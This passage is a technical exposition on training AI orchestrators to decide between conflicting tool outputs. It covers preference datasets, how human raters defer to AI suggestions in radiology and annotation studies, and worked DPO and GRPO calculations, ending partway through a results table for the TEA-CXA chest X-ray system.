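*TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer et al., 2026) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. It started from about 1.5 million tool-using conversations and had six small models attempt each assistant turn. Filtering kept about 4.5 million of the 9.65 million candidate pairs (46.8%). At TicToc's price, one human judgement per remaining pair would cost nearly $300,000.

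Some labels produced at this scale are imprecise. Pötzsch and colleagues warn that their checks measure agreement with the reference, so a rejected call may be a valid alternative. In one pair, the rejected response differs from the reference only in writing a currency code as "USD" instead of "usd". That would fail with a case-sensitive tool, but a person would see the two as the same request. A preferred call may also be wrong, because in some source conversations the assistant made an error and corrected it later.

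The data also lack cases in which no available tool is relevant. After training on TOUMAII, a three-billion-parameter model scored 77.6% on a set of real-world tool requests, compared with 76.5% before training and 75.2% after training on ToolRM's data. But the researchers found that the TOUMAII-trained model favoured making calls over abstaining, which they connect to the missing cases. TicToc avoids that imbalance by including many samples where people wanted no call.

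None of these datasets teaches an orchestrator which tool outputs to believe, because they score only the call and not what the tool returns. In the X-ray case, the orchestrator called both tools correctly, so both calls would receive full marks. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such scoring can miss the trust decision entirely. The paper builds reward models called ToolRM, using 30,000 pairs in which a fixed rule compares each response with a reference. A response scores 1 if neither it nor the reference contains a tool call, and 0 if the two contain different numbers of calls.

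Suppose the reference response to the X-ray question gives MedGemma's answer without making another call. Under this rule, a response that gives Lingshu's wrong answer would also score 1, because it makes no call either, and the two responses would not form a preference pair. A response that first calls a third tool to settle the disagreement would score 0. The rule works for judging the content of calls, but training on it alone would not favor the right diagnosis and could discourage the model from checking.

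Unlike human feedback, a reference call also can't capture that a check wasn't worth the resources it used, or that people prefer an answer that mentions the disagreement, as the annotators in *MemToC* generally did.

If people supply the correct answers, programs can still generate most of the data for teaching an orchestrator which tool to trust. Once a radiologist has marked the right answer to the X-ray question, a program can pair each of the two attempts that adopted MedGemma's answer with each of the six that adopted Lingshu's. One expert label then yields 12 preference pairs, all of which concern the choice of which tool to trust. The two responses in a pair may still differ in style, so the developer should match them for length and detail.

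### Which cases to label first

Expert time is limited, so a developer should have experts first label conflict cases, where the orchestrator and the tool give different answers and the choice of source therefore matters. Software can find these cases without human effort by running both on unlabelled questions and comparing their answers.

On type B questions in the worked example, the orchestrator and the tool disagree 45% of the time, and the orchestrator is right in two-thirds of those conflicts. To justify overriding the tool, the developer needs enough labels to show that this share is above one half. By the usual approximation, the number of conflicts required for a 95% interval is

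n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected share and d is its distance from one half. With p = 2/3 and d = 1/6, n is 30.7, so 31 conflicts are enough. They would turn up in about 69 questions. Labelling all 69 would take 38 more labels and reveal nothing further about which source to prefer.

That figure is a minimum because it assumes the sample comes out exactly as expected. With 31 conflicts, the interval would exclude one half only about half the time. For a roughly 80% chance of a clear result under a stricter exact test, a developer would need about 72 conflicts, drawn from 160 questions. Type A needs only 12 conflicts, drawn from about 44 questions, for about the same chance, because the tool is right in 86% of Type A conflicts.

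Mixing the types would waste most of this effort. Across all conflicts, the tool is right 53% of the time, and by the same formula it would take about 800 labels to distinguish that rate from 50%. The developer would then conclude that the orchestrator should always accept the tool's answer, which is the wrong policy for type B. It is better to group questions by anything the orchestrator can recognise, such as image type, and count conflicts separately in each group.

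The calculation can also be used to decide when to stop collecting labels for a group. If the orchestrator were right in 55% of type B conflicts, confirming this would take about 380 labels, and choosing the better policy would add only 4.5 points of accuracy on those questions. Labels would probably be more useful in another group, or for finding a signal that separates the tool's good answers from its bad ones.

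The price of each label depends on who can supply it. At TicToc's rates, five judgements on each of 31 conflicts would cost about $10, but labelling an X-ray conflict requires someone who can read X-rays. A few labels should also go to a random sample of cases where the orchestrator and the tool agree, to measure how often they are both wrong.

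## When the people giving feedback trust the tool too much

Human feedback can teach an orchestrator to override a bad tool only if the people giving the feedback notice that the tool was wrong. Suppose a radiologist is convinced by Lingshu's long but incorrect analysis of the chest X-ray and then sees that the orchestrator chose MedGemma's answer. The radiologist may mark this correct override as a mistake, and training will then make the orchestrator more likely to accept Lingshu's answer next time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of the same problem wherever AI assists raters, since people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

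### How deference gets into the labels

On type B questions, the orchestrator is right in two-thirds of its conflicts with the tool, so it should learn to keep its own answer. Suppose raters judge correctly whenever the tool is right, but follow it in a share b of the conflicts where it is wrong. The share of labels that favour overriding the tool is then

2/3 × (1 − b).

If b is 10%, 60% of the labels favor overrides, and the orchestrator learns the right policy. At 25%, the labels split evenly. At 40%, only 40% of the labels favor overrides, and an orchestrator that decides based only on question type learns to accept every type B answer. Its accuracy on type B falls from 75% to 60%, and its overall score falls from 85% to 77.5%. Collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong policy.

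The threshold is lower when the two sources are closer in quality. If the orchestrator is right in a share p of conflicts, most labels favour the tool once b exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). The threshold is 44% when p is 90%, but only 9% when p is 55%. A majority vote of five raters would raise the type B threshold from 25% to about 36% if the raters made their mistakes independently, but a persuasive wrong answer is likely to mislead several of them at once.

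Raters can also reject correct tool answers. If they do so in a share c of the conflicts where the tool is right, the share of labels favoring overrides rises by c/3. As a result, a less accurate rater can be more useful. A deferential rater with b at 40% and c at zero judges 73% of type B conflicts correctly, but only 40% of that rater's labels favor overrides. An independent rater who errs 30% of the time whichever source is right judges 70% correctly, and 57% of the labels favor overrides. Errors that are equally likely whichever source is right make the labels noisier, but most labels still favor the source that is right more often, as long as raters are right more than half the time.

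The effects of deference can also be hard to detect. If the developer tested both sources against the deferential rater's labels, the tool's accuracy on type B questions would appear to be 72% instead of 60%, and the orchestrator's would appear to be 63% instead of 75%. The test would seem to confirm that the orchestrator should accept the tool's answers.

### Radiologists who take advice from AI

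Some of the clearest evidence on deference comes from medical imaging, where researchers can compare a reader's decision with a reference diagnosis. These studies measure how readers respond to advice, and none trained a model on the readers' answers. Applying them to training feedback is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because a rater who has seen a tool's output also has to decide whether it is right.

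AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study, published by Song and colleagues in August 2026, in which 10 readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases. One AI assistant, GPT-5, worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. The other, GPT-4o, worked from the images and was right 27% of the time. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, readers worked first unaided and then with help from a randomly assigned assistant, and each case's author set the correct diagnosis.

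Readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions if they had more expertise (odds ratio 0.54) or more confidence in their own answers (0.80). Better-written explanations made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions (1.71) and less likely to reject correct ones (0.79). If a reader had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, an odds ratio of 0.54 would lower that chance to 35%, and one of 1.71 would raise it to 63%. In one case, a wrong diagnosis of synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, came with a persuasive explanation. Four of five readers accepted it, so a majority vote would have recorded the wrong diagnosis as correct.

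These are associations, so readers with more expertise may differ in other ways too. Explanations also don't always do harm overall. In a comparison reported by HealthManagement, radiologists who received GPT-4's advice with step-by-step reasoning had the best overall diagnostic performance, ahead of those who received a single diagnosis without reasoning or a list of five diagnoses.

In a 2023 experiment, experience did not fully protect radiologists from trusting a tool too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

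| Readers | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop probably somewhat overstates how much the radiologists deferred to the AI. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the team did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, so some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the figures to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate.

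AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in July 2026 and led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. In it, 10 readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases. Among the cancers the tool missed, the median reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the tool. Where the tool raised a false alarm, the share of cases readers correctly cleared rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool.

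Both changes mean that readers flagged fewer cases, and part of the reason may be that they became less willing to flag anything. But the result suggests that raters who are good at dismissing a tool's false alarms may still overlook problems the tool misses. Deference to the tool is also only part of the difficulty, because the median reader missed 29% of these cancers unaided, and hiding the tool's answer would not have prevented those errors.

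### Labelling with suggestions on the screen

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the closest evidence on labelling itself. Its 410 annotators assigned themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, to quotations from community conversations. Without suggestions, the majority of five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. When annotators could see GPT-4's labels, that share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented the labels. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

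Annotators worked no faster when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, but GPT-4's average score against their labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ordinary quality checks did not reveal the suggestions' effect on the labels. Annotators failed simple test questions about as often as before, and they reported more confidence in their work. Agreement among raters, which developers often treat as a sign of good labels, also rises when everyone sees the same suggestion.

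The task was subjective, so these results show that people moved towards the AI but not that their labels got worse. People may also be easier to sway on such questions than on ones with a definite answer.

### Judging before seeing the tool

The simplest remedy is to have raters record their own answer before they see the tool's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment immediately, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional answer. In the reference answers, a finding counted as present if at least half of 10 to 13 other radiologists had identified it.

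On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, readers who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. With so few readers, these small differences could be due to chance, but the group that answered first agreed with the AI significantly less often overall. Answering first took no more time. Readers changed their provisional answers in only 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI, so a developer who used the first answers as labels would lose few corrections.

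A rater has to see the tool outputs to judge the orchestrator's decision, but the developer can ask the rater to answer the question before seeing them. An answer key written without seeing the tool's output gives the same protection, and it is the remedy closest to current practice. The studies of the other labelling procedures described here did not train a model on the resulting labels, so the effect of those procedures on an orchestrator is unknown.

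### Hiding the source or the conclusion

A developer can also show the competing answers in random order without saying which came from the tool. This takes almost no effort, but it removes only the influence of the tool's name. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how often they adopted them. A long, confident analysis would still be persuasive if people didn't know it came from Lingshu.

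Hiding the tool's conclusion may work better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people use an AI fact-checker to help them check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. They compared the ratings with labels from high-quality human raters, focusing on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. Raters who saw its verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Those who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, which is not a significant difference.

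Showing two answers side by side has had mixed results. When Jain and colleagues presented opposing arguments from the fact-checker, raters did about as well as they did without help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, to benchmark questions on which it was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong.

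The veterinary and fact-checking studies both used two-way judgements, so their error rates can be used in the type B calculation. The table shows how the labels would divide if raters made errors at these rates on type B conflicts.

| Raters | Wrong when the AI was right | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Labels favouring the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists who saw the AI immediately | 4% | 38% | 43% |
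| Radiologists who answered first | 6% | 34% | 46% |
| Fact-checkers without help | 29% | 39% | 51% |
| Fact-checkers who saw evidence only | 21% | 36% | 50% |

None of these procedures would produce a clear majority for the right policy. Evidence made the fact-checkers more accurate, but mainly on sentences the AI had judged correctly, so it did not help here. The questions an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so a developer may need better raters or better reference answers as well as a better screen.

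Developers would also have to repeat such tests. Once the same pool of fact-checkers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked unaided.

### Specialists and later outcomes

Specialists cost more, and studies disagree about how well they resist a tool's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated "unremarkable" fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure rests on only 30 readings, however. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.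 Expert annotators in *The LLM Effect* (2024) also moved towards a language model's labels, and agreement rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions.

Asking specialists what an image shows may be safer than asking them whether to act on the tool's advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee radiologists who received incorrect AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they still chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

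A biopsy or long-term follow-up can settle some cases without relying on anyone's opinion of the tool. Follow-up can be slow, and in one of the Nottingham cases it took three years to confirm that a mammogram was normal. Old cases with known outcomes avoid the wait, but the tool may have been trained on them, which would make it look better than it is. Doctors also rarely order a biopsy when neither they nor the tool finds anything suspicious. Training only on biopsied cases would therefore leave out many of the cancers that a tool misses, so the developer also needs follow-up on a sample of cases that everyone considered normal.

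### Planting errors and weighting raters

A developer can measure deference by planting known tool errors in the labelling queue. By the approximation used earlier for conflict labels, about 41 planted errors are enough to distinguish a true b of 40% from the 25% threshold. Each one takes up a rater's judgement without adding a training label. The planted errors also need to be as convincing as the tool's natural errors, because obvious mistakes would make raters look more independent than they are. The test questions in the theme-labelling experiment show this risk, since they didn't detect a large shift towards the AI.

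The measured rate can then correct the totals. If b is 40% and raters never reject a correct tool answer, an override share of 40% implies a true share of 0.40 / (1 − 0.40), or 67%. This correction gives the right policy for type B questions as a group, but doesn't identify which labels favouring the tool are wrong.

Weighting raters by overall accuracy could make matters worse, because the deferential rater in the earlier example scored 73% and the independent one 70%. It is better to weight each label by its reliability, estimated from the rater's separate error rates on planted errors and on correct tool answers. When the deferential rater marks an override as right, the tool was certainly wrong, because this rater never rejects a correct tool answer. But the tool was right only 56% of the time when this rater sided with it. A developer who weighted the two kinds of label accordingly could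 still learn the right policy from a rater who trusts the tool too much.

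## Training on demonstrations and preference pairs

Once a developer has labels showing which tool answers were right, the most direct way to use them is to show the orchestrator examples of good decisions. Supervised fine-tuning needs one good response to each case, or demonstration, and DPO needs a preference pair. A developer can build both from the same conflict cases, in five steps:

1. Collect conflict cases, and use an answer key written without sight of the tool's output to mark which source was right. If the tool seldom errs, add some planted errors.
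2. Find a good response to each case. Give the orchestrator the question and the tool's output, let it answer several times, and keep an attempt that reaches the right answer. That attempt will accept the output if the tool was right and override it if the tool was wrong. A person needs to write a response only where every attempt failed.
3. Balance the set, so that it contains both justified acceptances and justified overrides.
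4. Fine-tune the model. For supervised fine-tuning, train on the good responses and leave the tool's output out of the loss. For DPO, pair each good response with an attempt at the same case that made the wrong choice.
5. Test the model on new questions. Measure how often it keeps a right answer against a wrong tool, and how often it gives up a wrong answer for a right one. Compare both rates with those from before training.

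If the tool was wrong and the orchestrator had no way of knowing the right answer, a demonstration that gives the right answer anyway teaches the model to assert things without evidence. A better demonstration would show the orchestrator making another call or telling the user that the result looks doubtful.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model on agents' transcripts can increase its reliance on surface patterns, and that researchers often test such models in settings too similar to the training setting to reveal the problem. For example, if one program wrote all the planted errors, an orchestrator might learn to recognise that program's style instead of learning to weigh evidence. The final test should therefore include errors from another source, preferably ones the tool made in normal use.

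### One preference pair by hand

For a single pair, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)]).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected response, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the frozen copy of the starting model gives to them. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β is often 0.1, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the frozen copy before the loss levels off. The bracket is the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one.

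Suppose the starting model in the X-ray case gives MedGemma's correct answer 25% of the time and Lingshu's wrong one 75% of the time. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose a few updates move the probabilities to 40% and 60%. The first logarithm is log(0.40/0.25) = 0.470, the second is log(0.60/0.75) = −0.223, and the bracket is their difference, 0.693. With β at 0.1, σ(0.0693) is 0.517 and the loss is 0.659.

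The odds have doubled, from 1:3 to 2:3, but the loss has fallen by only 5%. The odds can change much more with longer responses, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words. If training made each of 100 words 10% more likely, the whole response would become nearly 14,000 times more likely. This is another reason to match the two responses in style. If their phrasing differs, the model can lower the loss by changing how it writes, without changing which tool it follows.

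The loss also depends only on the odds between the two responses. If the probabilities had moved to 20% and 30%, with the other half going to answers that neither tool gave, the odds would still have doubled and the loss would still be 0.659, but the model would give the right answer less often than before training. So if a model adopts wrong results less often after training, that doesn't show that it has started giving right ones.

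### Why the set needs correct tool results

A developer worried about over-reliance might build preference pairs only from cases where the tool was wrong. The preferred response in every pair would then reject the tool's answer, and a model could satisfy all the pairs by rejecting every answer the tool gives.

The worked example shows what the downside of this would be. In 2,000 questions of each type, conflicts in which exactly one source is right divide as follows.

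| Question type | Only the tool is right | Only the orchestrator is right |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 475 | 75 |
| Type B | 300 | 600 |

If the developer makes one pair from each conflict, accepting is the preferred response in 86% of type A pairs, and overriding is preferred in 67% of type B pairs. For a model that can recognise only the type, the loss on type A is lowest when training multiplies the odds of accepting by a factor whose logarithm, times β, is log(475/75), or 1.85. With β at 0.1, that factor is about 100 million, while on type B the odds of accepting fall by a factor of about 1,000. The model therefore accepts nearly every type A answer and overrides nearly every type B answer, which is the best rule available to it and scores 85%.

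If the developer keeps only the 675 pairs in which the tool was wrong, the loss always falls as the odds of overriding the tool rise, so those odds keep rising on both types until training stops. A model that learned to override the tool every time would score 75% overall, the same as an orchestrator with no tool, and its accuracy on type A would drop from 95% to 75%.

For each type of question the orchestrator can recognise, the training set should keep pairs favouring overrides and pairs favouring acceptances in roughly the proportions that occur in use. An equal split within a type would teach the model nothing about that type, because the loss would be lowest when the odds of overriding the tool don't change. Keeping realistic proportions matters most with planted errors, because the developer chooses how many to add and can easily make a reliable tool look unreliable.

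### DPO on human judgements about time

The clearest success with preference pairs comes from TicToc, the dataset in which people judged whether an assistant should answer from an earlier tool result or call the tool again. Cheng and colleagues turned those judgements into pairs, each containing a tool call and a direct answer. People preferred the call in some cases and the direct answer in others, so a model that always or never calls the tool would get some pairs wrong.

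The training data covers 50 scenarios and the test data covers 26 different ones, so that a model could not do well by remembering similar conversations about the same subject. Fast-changing scenarios supply about a quarter of the training conversations but more than half of the test conversations. The separation is less strict than it sounds because some test scenarios closely resemble training scenarios. For example, ride-hailing in the test set is similar to taxi dispatch in the training set, and the test set's interface for emergency calls is similar to ambulance dispatch.

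Cheng and colleagues also changed the loss to reflect how strongly people preferred one response. They subtracted a margin from the quantity inside σ:

−log σ(β × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)] − δ), with δ = |S − 1.5|.

S is the average human score, from 0 for a direct answer to 3 for a tool call. If everyone agrees, the margin δ is 1.5, which raises the pair's starting loss from 0.693 to 1.70. With β at 0.1, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have to rise by a factor of about 3.3 million to cancel the margin.

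Under the paper's formula, pairs near a tie still contribute substantially to training, although the paper says they contribute very little. At the start of training, the strength of the update from a pair is proportional to σ(δ), which is 0.82 for a unanimous pair and 0.52 for a pair with an average score of 1.6, so the near-tie's update is almost two-thirds as strong. The margin may have mattered even less if the team trained only on the samples it kept for evaluation, since all of those have margins between 1.0 and 1.5. The paper doesn't compare its method with ordinary DPO, so the margin's contribution to the results is unknown.

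The team trained five models from the Llama, Ministral and Qwen3 families, each with three to eight billion parameters, for one pass through the data. The normalized alignment rate rose in all five. The paper plots each model's score before and after training, but its text gives no figures and describes the gains only as "massive". A model can't make a large gain on this measure just by calling tools more often or less often overall, so the models must have learned something about which cases need a call.

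The team didn't have enough computing resources to train models with more than eight billion parameters. A larger model might gain less from this training if it already judged elapsed time well, or more if it could apply what it learned to less familiar scenarios.

### Training against planted search errors

Yang and colleagues tried to train models to resist wrong search results and had far less success. They used no human raters. They took factual questions with known answers from existing datasets, paired them with synthetic search results, and compared four ways of training three models:

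- Supervised fine-tuning on 194 transcripts in which every search result was correct.
- Supervised fine-tuning on the same 194 transcripts plus 64 in which the model resisted a wrong result.
- DPO on 327 pairs, each with a wrong search result and a preference for resisting it.
- GRPO on 452 questions, each with one correct and one corrupted set of results, and a reward for a right final answer.

They then tested every model on the 418 search questions from their main experiment. The table gives accuracy when the search results were correct and the adoption rate when they were plausible but wrong, where lower is better. The figures for fine-tuning on only correct results are the starting values plus the reported changes, so they may be off by 0.1 points.

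| Model and measure | Before training | Fine-tuning, correct results only | Fine-tuning with resistance | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, accuracy | 92.8% | 91.6% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, adoption | 83.1% | 81.9% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy | 94.5% | 83.5% | 85.6% | 93.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, adoption | 68.8% | 80.9% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
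| Gemma-4-31B, accuracy | 95.5% | 88.3% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, adoption | 67.2% | 61.1% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% |

DPO was the only method that lowered adoption in all three models, but the reductions were small. The largest was in Qwen3-30B, where adoption fell from 83.1% to 78.4% and accuracy on correct results fell from 92.8% to 91.1%. For the other two models, the 95% intervals for the change in adoption include zero.

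Even Qwen3-30B's improvement would raise overall accuracy only if the search tool were fairly unreliable. Under the generous assumption that every wrong result the model stopped adopting became a right answer, training would gain 4.7 points on questions where the tool was wrong and lose 1.7 points where it was right. The tool would then have to be wrong on more than 27% of questions for training to help. The loss is uncertain, with an interval for the change in accuracy from −4.5 to +1.2 points, so the true threshold could be much higher or there could be no loss.

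All 327 pairs used wrong results, which could have taught the models to reject everything. Accuracy on correct results fell by at most 1.7 points, so this didn't happen. But the models changed so little in either direction that the experiment is weak evidence of how a larger set of one-sided pairs would affect them.

Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on correct results alone raised its adoption rate from 68.8% to 80.9%. When examples of resistance were added, the rate rose only to 78.6%, so for this model the examples slightly reduced the harm. For Gemma-4-31B, adding them raised adoption from 61.1% to 71.6% and accuracy from 88.3% to 91.9%, so they may have restored some of the model's general willingness to use search results.

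One likely cause of the damage is that Qwen3-30B wrote the training transcripts for all three models. Its own accuracy fell by only 1 to 2 points after fine-tuning, which could be due to chance, while GPT-OSS-20B lost 9 to 11 points and Gemma-4-31B lost 4 to 7. The models differ in other ways too, but the pattern is a good reason to select demonstrations from the orchestrator's own attempts. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also 20 times higher for fine-tuning than for DPO. This may be why fine-tuning changed the models more, whether it helped or hurt.

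### What the GRPO models had to learn from

GRPO raised adoption for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B and lowered it for Qwen3-30B. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the Qwen3-30B comparison is even weaker because the trained and untrained versions ran with different settings for handling context.

The training data may explain why GRPO made little difference. The 452 corrupted sets of results were divided equally among four kinds: plausible wrong answers, unrelated answers, invented answers, and a plausible wrong answer in one search result with the right answer in the other four. Only 113 of the 904 training prompts contained nothing but plausible wrong answers, while 452 contained correct ones. Across these two groups, the results were right 80% of the time. A model that could not tell the groups apart did best by accepting the results unless its own answer was more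 reliable than that, so this training could have rewarded an increase in adoption.

The models also had few chances to discover a better response because each made only four attempts per prompt. If a model adopted plausible errors 83% of the time during training, as Qwen3-30B did in the test, all four attempts would adopt the error on at least 47% of the prompts with such errors, and the model would learn nothing from those attempts. Reinforcement learning can do better than this on tool conflicts, as it did for TEA-CXA.

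Yang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation on Gemma-4-12B, in which a model writes its own answers and is trained on a teacher model's probabilities for each word. Three versions, trained with wrong results in 10%, 25% or 80% of cases, adopted between 80.6% and 82.2% of plausible errors, compared with 79.1% before training. Their accuracy with correct search results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%. The trained models received the planted answer in only 91 to 180 of the 418 test runs, compared with 359 before, so the training had disrupted how they searched as well as which results they accepted.

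Differences in the test setup limit how much these results can show. The untrained GPT-OSS-20B adopted 68.8% of plausible errors in this experiment but 81.4% in the main one, which used the same questions. That 12.6-point gap is larger than any training effect on adoption in the table, and the reported intervals don't account for it.

### A possible explanation for the difference

The two studies' results may differ because of the information the model was given. In TicToc, the input includes elapsed time, which together with the subject of the conversation largely determines what people prefer. The untrained models used that information poorly, and training could teach them to use it better. In the search experiment, the rewriting also removed the right answer wherever it appeared, even from web addresses, and searching again returned results altered in the same way. A plausible wrong result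 may therefore have contained nothing to distinguish it from a correct one, in which case no training method could have taught the model to tell them apart.

This is a hypothesis, and an obvious objection is that the model could have relied on its own knowledge. In the main experiment, Qwen3-30B answered 42% of the search questions correctly without a tool, and plausible errors replaced about 75% of those answers. It could therefore have avoided adopting the error on roughly 32 of every 100 questions by keeping its own answer, yet DPO lowered adoption by less than 5 points. The achievable reduction is smaller than 32 points suggests, because a model that is right 42% of the time has little reason to favor its own answers over a search engine's in general, and would have to identify which of them were reliable.

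The amount of training is another possible explanation. TicToc had between 2,000 and 3,600 training pairs, depending on whether the team included cases people were unsure about. The search experiment had 327, or about 82 updates at eight pairs per update and two passes through the data. It also trained only a small set of weights added to each model. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scales they tested. The TicToc task may also be easier to learn, since the model only has to choose between calling a tool and answering.

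A direct test would repeat the search experiment but attach to each result an accurate record of its source's past performance. Suppose half the results come from a source that is right 90% of the time, half come from one that is right 30% of the time, and the model alone is right 50% of the time. A model that used the record would accept the first source's results, use its own answer in place of the second's, and score 70%. Without the record, a model that accepted every result would score 60%, and it could do better only by finding some other cue.

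The researcher would use DPO to train two copies of the same model on the same questions, with some pairs that favour accepting correct results and others that favour resisting wrong ones. Both copies would be trained on the model's own attempts, but only one would be given the records. If the hypothesis is right, that copy should adopt far fewer wrong results from the weak source and still accept results from the strong one. The other copy should change little, or become less likely to accept results from either source. Untrained models made little use of reliability labels, so there is room for training to help.

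The reverse experiment would be to remove the timestamps from TicToc and train again. If most of the improvement disappeared, the models would have been relying on elapsed time. If it remained, they had probably learned which subjects change quickly and made little use of how much time had passed.

Another check would need no new training. Yang and colleagues tested their trained models only on plausible errors, but their invented answers, such as a year of 54543, are visibly wrong. Running the DPO models on those questions would show whether training helps more when the error is visible. If adoption stayed high both there and in the experiment with accurate source records, a missing cue would not explain the weak results, and the small amount of training would be the more likely cause.

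## Training with rewards

In reinforcement learning, the orchestrator has to find good responses itself, whereas demonstrations and preference pairs require a developer to supply them. In a tool conflict, the orchestrator can accept one answer in some attempts and the other answer in the rest, then learn from whichever was right.

### Learning which X-ray tool to trust

TEA-CXA, which Huai and colleagues presented in February 2026, applies this idea directly. Its orchestrator is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that can view the X-ray itself. It calls MedGemma and Lingshu, reads both answers and makes a final choice. If the tools conflict, its instructions tell it to trust one of them at random. The reward for an attempt is

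The orchestrator earns 1 point if its final answer matches the key, 0.1 if its tool calls have the right format, and 0.1 if it marks its answer as an answer. The reward is the sum of these points.

This reward doesn't depend on which tool the model followed. The model can still learn from it which tool to trust, because the more accurate a tool is on a type of question, the higher the average reward for following it on that type. In the type B conflicts of the worked example, accepting the tool's answer earns 0.33 on average and overriding it earns 0.67, excluding format points. Accepting is rewarded in a third of those conflicts, but overriding earns more over many questions.

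The instruction to choose at random matters because GRPO compares attempts at the same question. Suppose an untrained orchestrator follows the tool with the longer explanation 98% of the time. In 85% of groups of eight attempts, every attempt would follow that tool, and the model would learn nothing about the other one from those groups. If it chose between the tools at random, all eight attempts would follow the same tool in fewer than 1% of groups.

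### One update by hand

Suppose the orchestrator makes eight attempts at the X-ray question, all correctly formatted. Three adopt MedGemma's right answer and score 1.2, and five adopt Lingshu's wrong answer and score 0.2. The average is 0.575 and the standard deviation is 0.484. GRPO gives each attempt a weight, called its advantage:

- right attempts: (1.2 − 0.575) / 0.484 = +1.29
- wrong attempts: (0.2 − 0.575) / 0.484 = −0.77

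To see how far this update moves the model, treat each attempt as a single choice between the two answers, with a probability of 3/8 for MedGemma's. An attempt's effect on the log-odds of choosing MedGemma is its advantage multiplied by 5/8 if it chose MedGemma, or by −3/8 if it chose Lingshu. The average effect is

(3 × 1.29 × 0.625 + 5 × 0.77 × 0.375) / 8 = 0.48.

With a step size of 1, far larger than developers use, the log-odds would rise from −0.51 to −0.03, raising the probability of adopting MedGemma's answer from 37.5% to 49%.

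When all eight attempts trust the same tool, they normally earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, but a small difference in format can have a large effect. Suppose all eight adopt Lingshu's wrong answer, and one also contains a badly formatted call. That attempt scores 0.1 and the others score 0.2. Because the standard deviation is only 0.033, the badly formatted attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so training would make those seven wrong attempts more likely. ToolOrchestra (Su et al.) avoids this problem by discarding any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1.

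### How much TEA-CXA gained

Huai and colleagues divided 618 multiple-choice questions into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and rotated the parts so that every question was tested once. The last column of the table covers conflicts in which one of the tools was right.

| System | All questions | Right choice in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma alone | 66.7% | 44% (inferred) |
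| Lingshu alone | 70.2% | 56% (inferred) |
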